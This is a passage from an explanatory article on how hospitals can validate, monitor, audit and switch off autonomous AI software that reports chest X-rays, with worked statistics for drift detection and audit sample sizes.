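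Sonam Vadera's comparison of 82,761 British X-rays gave an almost identical first figure. Vadera also co-wrote the Birmingham team's conference abstract, *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs* (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, 2025). The two sets of X-rays may overlap, so the results should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

An audit should examine more than the error rate. *The medical algorithmic audit* proposes a framework for considering what errors the software could make in a given clinical task, which components could contribute to them, and what would happen to the patient as a result. Old X-rays are useful for that last step because the hospital knows what happened to the patients. Kale's team was working out what would have happened if ChestLink had missed a particular diagnosis in 2018. A missed pneumonia might have been found at the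 next visit two days later, and a missed tumour a year later. But X-rays from 2018 cannot show how the software handles equipment the hospital has bought since.

Kale, who calls himself "a bit of a sceptic optimist", thought that going straight to full use would be a step too far and wanted a period of shadow running first. He also warned that adopting the software nationally would multiply any error. Radiologists have different blind spots, but a single program installed in 100 hospitals would miss the same kind of tumour in all of them.

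### From old images to automatic reports

Oxipit recommends that a hospital first test the software on its past images, then run it under supervision, and only then let it report autonomously. The Royal College of Radiologists' advice covers the first two steps in more detail. Before the test, the hospital should agree on the lowest acceptable performance and record how well its current service works, because a minimum chosen after seeing the results tends to be one the software has met. The test should include images that the software rejects, or the hospital will overestimate how much work the software will save.

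In Oxipit's supervised step, the software writes preliminary reports on new patients, and hospital and company staff monitor those reports. In shadow or silent running, the people caring for the patients do not see the results. A radiologist who sees "normal" on the screen is more likely to agree, so silent running gives a fairer measure of the error rate. Supervised running shows whether deferred cases reach somebody on a Friday evening and whether doctors understand the reports. It makes sense to do both, starting with the silent period.

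Evidence is also easiest to collect during silent running, because radiologists are still reading everything. A hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, with software that would clear a fifth of them, can compare about 830 potential automatic reports with radiologists' reports every month. After the software goes live, each comparison requires an extra reading. The silent trial by Storey and colleagues ran for a year, so it included winter chest infections.

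The hospital can then begin automatic reporting with one clinic and a strict threshold. Nash and colleagues suggest labelling each report as AI-generated and letting the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's opinion. This would help the smoker with a cough and weight loss, if the doctor knows nobody has read the X-ray.

A new software version should go back through at least the first step, because an update that improves average performance can still make the program worse on one body part. *AI in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) compares two versions of one fracture program on hand and ankle X-rays for this reason.

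### Monitoring when nobody reads the images

Once the software is in use, its performance can decline because the whole stream of cases changes, which is called distribution shift. For example, the hospital may buy a new detector, a screening programme may invite older women, or a flu outbreak may fill the emergency department. Hospitals usually notice errors by comparing readers' opinions, but Nash and colleagues point out that this is impossible when no human reads the X-ray. They doubt that waiting for complaints will work, because staff report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

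It is also unclear who should monitor these systems after they are introduced. The Royal College of Radiologists left this monitoring out of its 2024 guidance because it considers it currently the industry's job, though it acknowledged that hospitals will need to do some of their own. In late 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, and the American College of Radiology (2025) was among those who replied.

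The fastest signals do not require anyone to know the right diagnosis. A hospital can track the brightness and sharpness of its images, patients' ages, the make of each machine and the software's scores. One standard way to compare recent scores with earlier ones is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F(s)* be the share of X-rays with a score of *s* or lower. The test finds the largest gap between the two periods:

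$$D = \max_s \lvert F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{earlier}}(s) \rvert, \qquad \text{alarm if } D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

With *n* = 10,000 scores from the silent period and *m* = 1,000 from the past week, the limit is 0.045. If 20% of X-rays scored low enough for an automatic report in the silent period and 26% did in the past week, the gap is at least 0.06 and the alarm goes off.

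Somebody then has to find out why, because the test cannot distinguish between possible causes. The hospital may have signed a contract to examine healthy employees, which would explain an increase in automatic reports, or a new detector may be smoothing away faint shadows. The test also raises a false alarm about 5% of the time, or two to three times a year if the hospital runs it weekly. It will miss a change that makes the answers worse but leaves the overall distribution of scores the same.

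The rejection rate is another early signal. If a hospital with about 960 chest X-rays a week normally has 19 rejections and suddenly has 35, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The software should count rejections separately for each machine and reason. When BoneXpert rejects a run of images from one room as "too sharp", someone has probably changed the settings there. A sudden drop in rejections also deserves attention, since an update may have disabled a check. But in a department that rates 300 bone ages a year and expects a handful of rejections, the rate changes too slowly to be a useful early warning.

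Hospitals could also borrow the laboratories' method and rerun a fixed set of X-rays with known answers after every update. This would detect a change in the software but not in the patients or the X-ray machines, because the test images stay the same.

Later diagnoses give the most direct evidence of harm. The hospital can search its records for patients diagnosed with lung cancer within a year or so of an automatic normal report, and a radiologist can re-examine the old X-rays. Because this method covers all the automatic reports, it finds rare misses that a random check could overlook. But it takes months and leaves out patients who went elsewhere, and a normal report may itself delay the diagnosis that would have exposed the error.

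Vara says that ATMON combines fast signals, such as mammography hardware status, system health and daily performance, with slower ones, such as the programme's cancer detection and recall rates. The cancer detection rate reacts very slowly. At 6.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a site would need about 14,000 examinations to have a 50% chance of distinguishing a 20% fall from random variation, which would take more than a year at 1,000 examinations a month. ATMON's ability to protect women therefore depends mainly on the faster signals, and Vara did not state in its announcement how quickly these have detected real problems. Gefter's remark that adequate methods do not exist came nine months before the certification. A European assessor was evidently satisfied, but outside researchers will need data to judge whether Gefter was wrong.

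### How many automatic reports to audit

A random audit is the only one of these methods that estimates the current error rate directly. Radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software has cleared. The size of the sample follows from the bound used earlier to choose a threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of misses is below a limit *p*, the hospital needs *n* X-rays without a miss, where

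$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a limit of one miss in 1,000 automatic reports (0.1%), this gives 2,995 X-rays without a miss, or 4,742 with one miss.

| Limit on misses | X-rays needed with no miss | X-rays needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,371 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Software that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate were 0.05%, half the limit, an audit of 2,995 X-rays would still find at least one miss 78% of the time. In the silent trial, 0.25% of automatic reports contained clinically significant misses, so that program would almost certainly fail an audit against a limit of 0.1%. A hospital should choose its limit based on the harm a miss would cause, then check whether the software has any chance of meeting it.

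Auditors also miss abnormalities. If they recognise only three quarters of those in the X-rays the software has cleared, 2,995 apparently clean X-rays support a limit of 0.13%, and the hospital needs about 4,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. It helps if the auditors do not know which X-rays the software has cleared. The hospital could mix these into radiologists' ordinary lists, which would also give radiologists some of the normal images that Nash and colleagues think they need to keep their judgement steady.

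If the hospital with 10,000 automatic reports a year audits 10% of them, it would take three years to reach 3,000 audited reports, and by then the software and the machines would probably have changed. The same audit would reveal a sharp deterioration much sooner. If the miss rate jumped to 1%, the auditors would find a miss about every five weeks, instead of the one a year they would find at 0.1%. A sensible plan is to gather the large sample during silent running and use the smaller continuing audit to look for sudden change.

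Small hospitals could reach 3,000 sooner by pooling their audits through a registry such as the ACR's, but the pooled figure could hide a single bad site, as RBfracture's overall sensitivity did. A registry therefore needs to report each hospital's results separately, even when the numbers are small.

### Switching it off

The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to agree in advance on how to respond to an immediate safety concern, and to stop using the product until the manufacturer has fixed the problem. ATMON automatically returns to full radiologist reading when its signals go outside set limits. With an automatic switch, nobody has to argue for turning the software off on a busy day, when the department would lose the most by doing so.

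The switch is useful only if people can take over the work. At the hospital in the example, radiologists would have about 27 more chest X-rays to read each day. That is manageable if they have kept some time free, but not if the hospital has cut posts because of the software.

Stopping new reports also does not help patients who have already received one. If the problem began with a detector installed three weeks earlier, up to 580 people may have an unreliable normal report. The hospital has to be able to find those X-rays, have radiologists read them, and contact the patients whose reports were wrong.
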